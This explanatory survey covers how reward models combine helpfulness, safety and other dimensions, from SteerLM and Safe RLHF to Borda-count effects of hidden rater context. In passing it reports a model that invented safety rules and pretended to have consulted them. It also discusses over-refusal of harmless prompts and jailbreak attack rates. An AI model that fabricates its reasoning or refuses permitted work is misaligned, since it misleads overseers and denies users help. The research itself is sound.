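Dong and colleagues first trained a language model to predict attribute scores from the human ratings in Open Assistant. They used this predictor to score more conversations, including Anthropic's preference data, which had no attribute ratings. Then they trained a second model to reproduce each response from the prompt and the response's scores, written as a list such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". Finally, they used this second model to generate new responses at the highest quality setting, scored them with the predictor, and trained the second model again on the results.

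Training the second model is ordinary text prediction with the scores added to the input:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, v, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, v is the list of scores, and yₜ is the next word or piece of a word in the response. Bad responses are useful under this scheme because the model learns them as examples of low scores, whereas plain imitation would teach it to copy them.

Once the model is trained, the developer fills in the desired scores. In NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, a tutorial for programmers, the sample request sets quality and all five HelpSteer attributes to 4, and toxicity, humor and creativity to 0. The HelpSteer2 team later lowered the requested scores for complexity and verbosity to 2, because responses in the new dataset were about three times as long as in the old one. A weighted sum can't target a middle value like this, because its weight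 on verbosity always favors either longer or shorter answers, depending on whether the weight is positive or negative.

The requests change what the model writes, though some have more effect than others. With humor set to 9, the model answered a question about a good way to spend a day with "By spending it with you, of course!" With humor at 6 or below, it responded to a request for a joke by writing that it didn't know any. In HelpSteer, raising the requested verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity had a much weaker effect, moving the reading level from US grade 8.5 to 9.1. Toxicity also changed only slightly. On 100 prompts meant to provoke bad behavior, an automatic toxicity score rose from 0.063 at the lowest setting to 0.104 at the highest.

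One reason for the weak effects is that nothing in the original method checks whether a response has the requested scores. SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced with HelpSteer2, adds such a check. It starts from Bayes' rule:

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)

When asked for scores a on prompt x, an ideal model would write response y with a probability proportional to the product of two estimates. The reward model estimates how likely the response is to have those scores, and an ordinary language model estimates how likely the response is in the first place. If two responses are equally likely to begin with, and the reward model gives one a 60% chance of having the requested scores and the other 20%, the ideal model would write the first one three times as often as the second. The original SteerLM model wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the team used these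 ratios to train it towards the ideal.

The early experiments offer mixed support for separate attributes. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers to 80 questions and expressed each model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's. Training on Open Assistant without ratings gave 79.7%, and adding the human ratings raised this to 96.2%. But the researchers attribute the gain mainly to the quality rating, which is an overall judgement. Length may also have contributed to the scores, since the finished model's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher scores.

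Another step in the same experiment gives stronger support for using a predictor. Replacing human ratings with the predictor's raised the result from 98.1% to 102.7%. Dong and colleagues think the predictor smooths out annotators' mistakes and differences in how harshly they rate, which would help with an overall rating as well as with separate ones.

Researchers still use SteerLM's way of labelling responses as a point of comparison. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a study of how to control language models, includes among its baselines a model trained on prompts that began with a list of attributes and levels.

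### UltraFeedback

Hiring enough people to fill in several scales is expensive, and Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, gave the work to GPT-4. They collected 63,967 instructions and drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each one, which produced 255,864 responses. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- Instruction following is whether the response sticks to what the user asked for.
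- Truthfulness is whether it fits the facts and the instruction, without contradicting itself.
- Honesty is whether it expresses uncertainty where it should.
- Helpfulness is whether it gives useful and correct information.

Cui and colleagues separated the aspects to make the task less ambiguous. They described each score level to GPT-4, asked it to explain each score, and showed it all four responses at once so that it would apply the same standard to each. In a separate pass, GPT-4 read each response alone, wrote a critique with advice for improvement, and gave an overall score. The dataset therefore has both aspect scores and an overall score for each response.

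Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four aspect scores and another on the overall score, adding the same human preference data to both. Across four test sets, the first predicted human choices correctly 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. Most of the difference comes from one test set of answers to questions, where accuracy was 65.2% and 62.0%. The researchers suggest that separate aspects give a more precise assessment, but note that GPT-4 rated four responses together for the aspect scores and one at a time for the overall score. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

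Some of the overall scores were also wrong. The data-labelling company Argilla sorted the responses by score and noticed that some with the top overall score of 10 were poor and had highly negative critiques from GPT-4. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, reported it as a bug, and trained its own assistant, Notus, using the aspect ratings instead of the overall scores.

The bug in the data shows a practical advantage of keeping several records of each judgement. The critiques made the error visible, and Argilla could use the aspect ratings instead. If the dataset had contained only the overall scores, a user would have had to reread the responses to find the problem. The bug is not evidence that GPT-4 judges overall quality badly.

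Many developers nonetheless reduce the four ratings to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training. For *Helpful or Safe?* (2026), researchers rescored 500 of these pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models picked the chosen response in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a model that scores safety did so in only 45.2%, slightly less than chance. The researchers took this as a sign that the labels favor helpfulness over safety. The evidence is thin because it rests on one safety model, and Cui and colleagues had not deliberately included conversations about safety. If most pairs raise no safety issue, a safety model would pick the chosen response in about half of those pairs.

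Wang and colleagues, who built HelpSteer, were sceptical of using GPT-4's ratings because nobody had checked them against human ones and because OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models.

### What the HelpSteer scales leave out

HelpSteer has no scale for safety, honesty or tone. Coherence covers consistency of style, so a response that is rude from start to finish can still get a 4 for coherence. The HelpSteer2 guidelines address honesty only in passing, telling annotators to prefer a response that admits it has no internet access to one that makes up facts, but they include no separate score for unjustified confidence.

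The HelpSteer2 guidelines include a sixth item, a pass-or-fail rating for safety. Grounds for failure include hate speech, profanity and promoting acts that harm people's health. In one sample item, a response blames eczema on a tainted soul and advises the user to wash more and seek spiritual guidance. It fails on safety and gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence. The reward model predicts only the other five attributes, not safety.

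In the warfarin example, Answer A's dangerous advice would therefore affect the reward mainly through correctness and helpfulness. An equally wrong answer about a bus timetable could get the same five scores. The 70B reward model still scored 92.8 on RewardBench's safety questions, which surprised Wang and colleagues. But those questions test whether a model prefers a refusal when a user asks for something unsafe. The warfarin question is innocent, and the danger comes from a factual error in the answer.

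HelpSteer also includes an overall judgement among its attributes. The HelpSteer2 guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so the dataset combines overall and per-attribute ratings. A factual error lowers the correctness score and usually the helpfulness score too, so it usually counts twice in the weighted sum. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues later trained a reward model on the helpfulness ratings alone, and it did slightly better on RewardBench than the model trained on all five attributes.

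Some dimensions may not suit a sliding scale. Dong and colleagues used only seven of Open Assistant's 13 labels for SteerLM. They left out hate speech and personal information, among others, because a developer would always want these switched off. They kept toxicity adjustable for uses such as game characters, but suggested that providers could withhold some controls from users who had not shown an acceptable reason to need them.

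## The case for treating some dimensions as limits

A weighted sum lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. This is how Answer A, which gave dangerous advice about ibuprofen, beat Answer B when helpfulness and tone counted double. Some researchers think no choice of weights should allow this, so they treat safety, honesty or correctness as a limit. An answer must meet a minimum standard on that dimension before its charm or completeness counts. Driving examiners similarly fail a candidate who runs a red light, even if the rest of the test goes well.

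*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, applies the idea to correctness:

reward = F1 + gate(F1) × extras, where gate(F1) = F1 × sigmoid(F1)

F1 is a correctness score from 0 to 1. The extras include points for grounding an answer in evidence and deductions for cost and repetition. The gate is 0 for a wrong answer and rises to 0.73 for a fully correct one, so a response gets no credit for good habits until its answer is at least partly right. A limit can also enforce honesty. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) trained a model to look up safety rules before answering. The model sometimes invented the rules and pretended to have looked them up, so the paper gave every such response a reward of 0, whatever its other merits.

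### Llama 2's two reward models

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open models, describes a simple way to give safety priority. Annotators compared some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for safety, with separate guidelines for each. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could be preferred for helpfulness but not for safety. Before training, Meta dropped every safety pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, which built the priority into the data. It then trained two reward models, one mainly on the helpfulness comparisons and the other mainly on the safety comparisons.

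During reinforcement learning, the team switched between the two scores:

- reward = safety score, if the prompt has a risk tag or the safety score is below 0.15
- reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.10 and a helpfulness score of 0.95 gets an overall score of 0.10. If its safety score rises to 0.20, its overall score rises to 0.95, and further gains in safety don't increase it. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't affect the overall score.

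The switch doesn't guarantee that a safe response gets a higher reward than an unsafe one. On an untagged prompt, a safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a lower reward than the unsafe response, which gets 0.10. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The risk tags were therefore important, because they applied the safety score to suspicious prompts regardless of the threshold.

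### Safe RLHF

A few months later, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the switch with a limit on average harm. Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer would rank higher on helpfulness and a refusal would rank higher on harmlessness.

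The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model, C, which gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. The labels give these scores a zero point, which marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. The assistant's training then had this goal:

maximise the average of R, subject to: average of C + d ≤ 0

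Developers can tighten the limit by raising the constant d. The team set d to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to 3 in the other two, so in those later rounds the average cost had to fall to −3.

To enforce the limit, the algorithm rewards each response with R − λC. The multiplier λ acts as the price of harm, and the algorithm adjusts it as training proceeds:

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average of C + d)

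Suppose λ is 1 and α, which controls the speed of adjustment, is 0.04. If the average cost is 5 points over the limit, λ rises to 1.22 and harmful responses lose more reward. If it is 5 points under, λ falls to 0.82 and helpfulness counts for more. Safe RLHF therefore also uses a weighted sum at any moment, but developers choose how much harm to accept and the algorithm finds the weight.

Dai and colleagues compared this adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable one. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the team's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the model more helpful. That fall can't be attributed to the adjustable weight alone, because the team also collected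 new preference data in each round and added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from earlier versions of the model.

### What followed Safe RLHF

A limit on the average allows very safe answers to make up for dangerous ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe. Dai and colleagues had wanted a limit on every response, but settled for the average because it was much easier to train for.

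Peng and colleagues replaced C in the penalty with the larger of C and 0, so that harmless responses count as zero and can't offset harmful ones. They tested the change on Alpaca-7B, the model that Dai and colleagues had also started from. The Safe RLHF version had an average cost of −12.50, far below the limit, yet the cost model still rated 9.4% of its responses unsafe. With the new penalty, the figure was 3.9%. The new method had trained against that same cost model, so GPT-4's verdicts are a fairer test. GPT-4 judged 72.03% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 51.16% for Safe RLHF, which is a clear improvement but still far from every response being safe.

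Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, addressed a different weakness. A model can meet the limit by luck on the prompts used to check it. They set some prompts aside, measured the finished model's costs on them, and calculated an upper bound on the true average:

upper bound = average cost + t × (standard deviation / √number of responses)

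The value of t depends on how confident the developer wants to be, and is about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large sample. If 400 responses have an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 3, the upper bound is 0.05. That exceeds a limit of 0, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. With 1,600 responses and the same average and standard deviation, the bound would be −0.08 and the model would pass. The guarantee still covers only the average cost, and only harm that the cost model can detect.

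Other researchers have extended the method to new settings. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same kind of multiplier for models that read images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes an answer.

### OpenAI's safe-completions reward

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that this approach was fragile. The model o3 gave full details of a circuit for igniting fireworks when asked, but refused outright when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously.

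The team's alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the user's intent. One reward model scores helpfulness, h, and another scores safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 if the response fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it severely or definitely violates the policy, and in between for minor or borderline cases. A response with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. Helpfulness, h, can be direct, which means doing what the user asked, or indirect, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal. A high score on either is enough for a high h, so a model that can't safely comply can still get a good reward.

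Multiplying helpfulness (h) by safety (s) sets an absolute limit only when s is 0. A borderline response with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 earns 0.45, more than the 0.40 for a fully safe response with h = 0.4. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the policy counts as borderline. The policy also has to cover medical errors for a false claim about warfarin to lower s.

To test the approach, the team trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. Human reviewers compared their responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They also favored that model when asked which response better balanced helping and avoiding harm.

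This is good evidence against training models simply to comply or refuse. It is weaker evidence for multiplying the two scores, because the team also changed the example answers that the model imitated before reinforcement learning and did not test a weighted sum of the same scores.

Later work has continued to explore constructive refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on refusals that include explanations and safer alternatives, and its own method keeps the refusal while making it more useful.

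### Average, product and threshold

For the two answers about ibuprofen, the rules' results differ most when raters disagree about how dangerous Answer A is. The table shows the winner under each rule as A's safety rating rises from 0 to 3 while the other ratings stay the same. The product rule divides helpfulness and safety by 4 to put each on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold rule rejects any answer with a safety rating below 2, then picks the remaining answer with the highest average, counting helpfulness and tone double.

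| Rule | A's safety = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five ratings, equal weights | B | B | B | B |
| Average, helpfulness and tone doubled | A | A | A | A |
| Helpfulness × safety | B | B | Tie | A |
| Safety at least 2, then the doubled average | B | B | A | A |

With A's safety rating at its original 0, only the doubled average picks A, the dangerous answer. The equal-weight average picks B, but only because B is far ahead on correctness and honesty as well as safety. The product and the threshold reject A even though it is more helpful. Both pick A once its safety rating reaches 3, which is harder to defend if its advice is still wrong. A limit on correctness would still reject A, which scores only 1 out of 4 there.

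Multiplying all five ratings would be a mistake, because a 0 on any one of them would make the product 0, and tone is rarely important enough to rule out an answer by itself. If B were a little ruder and got 0 for tone, its product would be 0, the same as A's.

Multiplying scores can have the same effect as setting a threshold. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a study of how to stop models from writing too much, multiplies the main reward by a bonus for brevity. If the main reward can only be 0 or 1, correctness acts as a threshold, because a wrong answer gets 0 however short it is. If the main reward can take values in between, there is no sharp cutoff, and brevity adds more to the score as the main reward rises. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026) uses both a product and a threshold. It combines quality and safety in a weighted product, and sets the reward to 0 if a response violates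 critical safety conditions.

A weighted sum can also act as a limit if its safety weight is large enough. If the safety score can only be 0 or 1, and its weight exceeds the largest difference the other terms can make combined, no unsafe answer can outscore a safe one. This guarantee is lost when safety has many levels, because a large gain in helpfulness may again outweigh a small loss of safety.

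### Do limits reward needless refusal?

The safest answer to almost any question is an unhelpful one. If a user asks about ibuprofen and the assistant replies only "Please ask your doctor", that reply passes any safety threshold. A model that can't distinguish good medical advice from bad may learn that refusing is safest.

Meta saw signs of this with Llama 2. As the team added more safety data, the model refused more harmless requests. It refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for the recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

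In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model answer safety prompts from the Safe RLHF data and helpfulness prompts from HelpSteer2, with 16, 32 or 64 responses per prompt. An AI grader scored helpfulness from 1 to 5, and a separate classifier judged whether each response was safe. On the safety prompts, more than 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and generating more responses did not raise the best scores.

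The researchers then applied a threshold rule, training models on pairs in which the preferred response was the best of the safe ones. When they trained for one goal after the other, at least 97.5% of the models' responses were harmless, but the models won only 34% to 46% of helpfulness comparisons with the version they had started from. Training for both goals together raised that win rate to between 53% and 54%.

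Huang and colleagues attribute the conflict between safety and helpfulness to the prompts. If a prompt asks only for something harmful, no response can be both safe and directly helpful, no matter how many times the model tries. They therefore rewrite such prompts to include a legitimate request as well, so the model can do well on both dimensions. In their experiments, this raised the average reward by 4.6% when they trained for all the goals together.

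The 30% figure shows that safe answers are often unhelpful, but not how many of the refusals were needless. An answer to someone who asks for help with a crime should often score low on direct helpfulness. Refusals of harmless prompts, like those in Meta's test, are better evidence of overcaution.

Developers can also change the reward. With safe completions, a bare refusal has a helpfulness score near 0, so its reward is near 0. This creates the opposite problem, because a severe violation also has a reward of 0. Suppose a model that tries to answer writes a safe response with a reward of 0.5 half the time and a dangerous response the other half. Trying then has an average reward of 0.25, which is higher than the reward for a bare refusal. If each dangerous response had a reward of −1 instead of 0, the average for trying would be −0.25 and refusing would score higher. A useful refusal with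 a reward above 0.25 would score higher than trying even without that penalty, which is a good reason to score indirect helpfulness.

Several newer methods penalise needless refusal directly:

- *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) mixes harmless prompts into the training data and deducts points when the model refuses them. The safety term has to carry a much larger weight than this deduction. With roughly equal weights, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests.
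- The researchers who punished invented rules also gave up to 0.5 points for safety on sensitive prompts and 1 point for complying. A safe refusal therefore misses most of the available reward.
- *AUDITPLAN* (2026) makes the model write a plan before it answers. A safe answer with the wrong plan gets a penalty, so a model can't do well by refusing without having recognised the actual threat.

### Where to put the threshold

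Critics also object that thresholds are arbitrary. Llama 2's rule treats safety scores of 0.14 and 0.16 very differently, although the reward model can't measure safety that precisely. Safe RLHF set its limit by hand and changed it after the first round. If the threshold for the warfarin answers were 3 instead of 2, B would win even when A's safety rating was 2.

Thresholds and weights are both arbitrary, but a threshold is often easier to check. Meta could report how many unsafe responses scored below its threshold of 0.15 and how many scored above it. Dai and colleagues' threshold of zero corresponds to a boundary that annotators had marked, though their later limit of −3 has no such clear meaning. A graded score like OpenAI's avoids a sudden jump in the reward, but someone still has to decide which violations get 0 and which get 0.5.

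### Weights that depend on the prompt

A request for a poem and a request for a dangerous chemical call for different priorities. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pragma-VL* that a single fixed balance between helpfulness and safety makes models refuse harmless requests and overlook hidden risks. They work with models that read both images and text, where the accompanying picture can make an otherwise harmless question risky.

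For each question, GPT-4o scored six responses from −2 to 2 on helpfulness and harmlessness, then chose one of five pairs of weights:

| Type of request | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Completely harmless | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mostly harmless | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Grey area, with a real trade-off between the responses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clear potential risk | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Explicitly dangerous, illegal or severely unethical | 0.0 | 1.0 |

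GPT-4o repeated this five times, and the team shifted the weights towards the dimension with more consistent scores. The team then trained a reward model to predict both scores and their weighted combination, and used the combination to guide the assistant's training.

Wen and colleagues compared Pragma-VL with their own version of Safe RLHF-V, whose thresholds they call rigid and sensitive to settings. On the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attacks meant to provoke harmful responses succeeded 31.66% of the time with Pragma-VL and 43.20% with Safe RLHF-V. Pragma-VL also did better on most measures of helpfulness and harmlessness.

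Part of this advantage came from extra training that taught the model to notice risks in images. Without that step, Pragma-VL still beat Safe RLHF-V on resistance to attacks, at 38.77%, but did worse on two of the other safety measures. GPT-4o supplied the training scores and also judged many of the tests, which may have favored Pragma-VL. The results are promising for prompt-dependent weights but don't establish that such weights are safer than a limit.

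The warfarin question shows how they could fail. With the helpfulness and safety ratings used earlier, A beats B whenever helpfulness has more than two-thirds of the weight. A grader might well call a question about back pain completely harmless and give safety no weight, so A would win. Pragma-VL's scoring guide reduces this risk somewhat by giving −2 for helpfulness to misleading information that would make the user's situation worse, but only if the grader spots the error.

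Limits can depend on the prompt as well. Meta used risk tags to determine when only safety counted, and OpenAI's policy has separate rules for each category of request. A developer could also let the weights vary with the prompt but apply them only to answers that have already passed a fixed safety check. On the warfarin question, A would then lose even if the grader put all the weight on helpfulness, provided the check flagged A's advice as dangerous.

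## What one number can and cannot represent

Even methods that treat safety as a limit give the training algorithm a single number for each response. The common objection that one number can't cover several dimensions is therefore too broad. It combines three separate questions: whether a score can express a given ranking of responses, whether people's judgements form a ranking at all, and whether anyone can tell from the score what went into it.

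### Strict priority in a single score

A ranking is complete if it settles every pair of responses. It is transitive if, whenever A ranks above B and B above C, A also ranks above C. Any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many responses has a matching score, because one can give each response a point for every response it beats. The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed out that transitivity is also necessary for such a score (*Intransitivity of Preferences*, 1969), so no set of numbers can match a ranking that goes in a circle.

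Strict priority among dimensions is transitive, so a single score can express it. Suppose a developer puts safety first, then correctness, honesty, helpfulness and tone, and wants each dimension to matter only when two answers tie on all the earlier ones. With whole-number ratings from 0 to 4, this formula does the job:

score = 625 × safety + 125 × correctness + 25 × honesty + 5 × helpfulness + 1 × tone

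One more point of safety adds 625 to the score, while perfect ratings on the other four dimensions add only 624 in total. The weights work like the place values of a five-digit number in base 5. The dangerous answer about ibuprofen scores 199, and the curt, safe one scores 3,111.

The formula needs exact ratings, but a reward model predicts decimals. If its safety prediction is off by 0.04, the total changes by 25 points, more than helpfulness and tone can contribute together. When two answers are equally safe, small prediction errors would often determine which one scores higher.

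Even with perfect measurement, no single score can express strict priority between continuous quantities, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. Suppose safety and helpfulness can each take any value from 0 to 4, and helpfulness matters only when two answers are equally safe. At each level of safety, the most helpful answer must score higher than the least helpful one, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different safety levels can't overlap, because a safer answer always scores higher. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every safety level would need its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 4 than there are fractions, so no such score exists. Five-point scales avoid this problem because they have only five levels.

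A ranking also determines only the order of the scores. Scores of 1 and 2 would represent the same preference between the two ibuprofen answers as 199 and 3,111. But reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over many responses, so the sizes of the gaps between scores affect which risks the assistant learns to take. The developer has to get those sizes from something other than the ranking.

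### Judgements that go in a circle

Consider three answers to a different question:

| Answer | Correctness | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A rater who picks whichever answer wins on more dimensions prefers A to B for its correctness and clarity, B to C for its correctness and tone, and C to A for its clarity and tone. Each answer wins once and loses once, so a Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every pair, even if raters always make these choices. Its loss stays at chance level, 0.69 per comparison, and more data of the same kind won't reduce it. Adding the ratings with equal weights also produces a tie, at 6 points each, but the separate ratings still show how the answers differ.

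Some people do choose this way. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), describe an experiment in which Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The choices of 17 students formed a cycle, and all 17 cycles ran in the direction that counting dimensions predicts. If the cycles had been random mistakes, the chance of all 17 running the same way would have been about 1 in 65,000. The other 45 students ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them by intelligence. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, drew the strong conclusion that in many economic situations utility theory can't even approximate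 people's actual preferences.

Tversky produced cycles with a different rule, in which people choose by the most important dimension unless the difference is small, in which case they choose by the next one. Suppose a rater puts correctness first but ignores a one-point difference and picks the clearer answer instead. If three answers have correctness and clarity ratings of (2, 4), (3, 2) and (4, 0), the rater prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, both for clarity. But the rater prefers the third to the first, because a two-point difference in correctness is too big to ignore. The rule is tempting when ratings are noisy, since a small difference may not be real.

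In Tversky's main experiment, students chose between gambles that ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. The odds were drawn as sectors of a disc, so small differences were hard to see. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight whose early choices suggested a cycle, and showed them each pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and the departure from transitivity was statistically significant for five. In 75% to 85% of trials, one student chose each gamble over the next, which had slightly better odds, but the same student chose the first gamble over the last in only 15%. Interviewed afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

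Because of the screening, these numbers don't show how common cycles are. Later researchers have also questioned whether the choices were intransitive, because a person whose ranking is consistent at any moment but changes between trials can produce a similar pattern. Any single ranking must contradict at least one of the five preferences in that student's cycle, so under this explanation the five rates could add up to at most 400%. They add up to 410%, but with only 20 trials per pair, the excess could easily be chance.

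Tversky also proved a general result about people who compare options one dimension at a time, convert each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. With three or more dimensions, their choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the difference in subjective value. A rater who ignores small differences, or gives extra weight to very large ones, will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A for some set of answers. Choosing the answer that wins on the most dimensions also violates the condition, because a narrow win then counts as much as a wide one.

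The usual training data could hardly reveal such cycles. HelpSteer2-Preference has two responses per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors compared up to nine responses, but they had to rank them, and a ranked list can't contain a cycle. Neither can separate numerical ratings. Bar-Hillel and Margalit warn that valuing each option on its own can hide a cycle as well as prevent one.

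They also argue that cyclic choices are not always irrational, although they can leave the chooser worse off. No option in a cycle is the best, and in a knockout contest the order of the matches determines the winner. A developer who starts by comparing answers A and C from the table ends up with B, because C beats A and B then beats C, while one who starts with A and B ends up with C.

### One score, many possible weights

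Suppose a rater is perfectly consistent and does weigh the dimensions by a fixed formula. The rater's choices may still fit several formulas. The table gives the scores of three answers under two sets of weights, one of which favors correctness and the other tone:

| Correctness, tone | 2 × correctness + 1 × tone | 2 × correctness + 3 × tone |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 10 | 18 |
| 4, 1 | 9 | 11 |
| 2, 2 | 6 | 10 |

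Both formulas rank the answers in the same order, so a developer who sees only the choices can't tell which formula the rater used. But they rank a new pair of answers, rated (4, 2) and (3, 3), differently. The first formula scores the more correct answer higher, 10 to 9, and the second scores the kinder one higher, 15 to 14. A reward model that learned the wrong formula would fit all of its training data but get this pair wrong.

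More varied comparisons narrow the range of possible weights. Repeated comparisons do too, because the share of raters who choose an answer indicates the size of the gap between the two answers as well as its direction. But if two dimensions always rise and fall together, as helpfulness and correctness nearly do in HelpSteer2, no number of comparisons will separate their weights. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows each answer's ratings, which a dataset of choices alone doesn't contain.

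### Raters who weigh the dimensions differently

A dataset usually combines the choices of many raters, but the reward model's input doesn't include who made each choice or what they cared about. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context". It includes anything that affects a judgement but is not in the input, such as the rater's identity, a passing mood, or an instruction to judge safety instead of helpfulness.

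They proved that a Bradley–Terry model then ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule in which each response's score is its average chance of beating the others. Suppose five raters rank three answers. Three of them care most about warmth and two about accuracy:

| Place | Three raters who put warmth first | Two raters who put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Warm answer | Balanced answer |
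| 2nd | Balanced answer | Cold answer |
| 3rd | Cold answer | Warm answer |

The warm answer beats each of the others by three votes to two, for an average of 60%. The balanced answer gets 40% against the warm one and 100% against the cold one, an average of 70%, so the reward model scores it highest. That may be a sensible compromise, but the warm answer would have come first if nobody had written the cold one. The ranking of two answers therefore depends on what else is in the dataset. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can rank another option above one that would win every head-to-head vote.

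Raters can also benefit from voting insincerely under this rule. If the three raters who like warmth falsely rated the balanced answer worse than the cold one, the balanced answer's average would fall to 40% and the warm answer would win. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but users with a stake in the assistant's behavior might.

Choices also leave out how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from a mention of the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Users gain 3.2 units on average, but four out of five choices go against the mention, so the reward model learns to score it lower. Regression on ratings would recover the average if the ratings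 reflected these values accurately, but a 0 to 4 scale leaves little room to express a gain of 20 units, and raters who use the scale differently would distort the average.

The two methods agree in some cases. If hidden context only adds random variation of the same kind to every response, Bradley–Terry scores rank the responses by average value. In general, though, even unlimited comparisons don't contain enough information to recover that ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think the average is always better, since it can give a few people with extreme preferences great influence.

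The proof assumes that raters compare every pair of responses equally often and that the reward model can learn any score for any response. Real datasets fall far short of this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* relays another caution about the comparison with voting, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while an assistant can produce endless variations on an answer and changes as developers collect more data.

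To test whether the problem arises in practice, Siththaranjan and colleagues used the Anthropic data in which some workers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then had them score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness. On ordinary requests, however, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer in only 49.5% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The combined model picked the more helpful answer in 68.2% of pairs but scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts.

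The researchers' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one. A response that some raters would love and others would hate gets a wide range. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness data, 77% when it learned from the harmlessness data, and only 53% when it learned from both. The drop suggests that the model can detect a mixture of standards without labels showing which goal each worker had judged.

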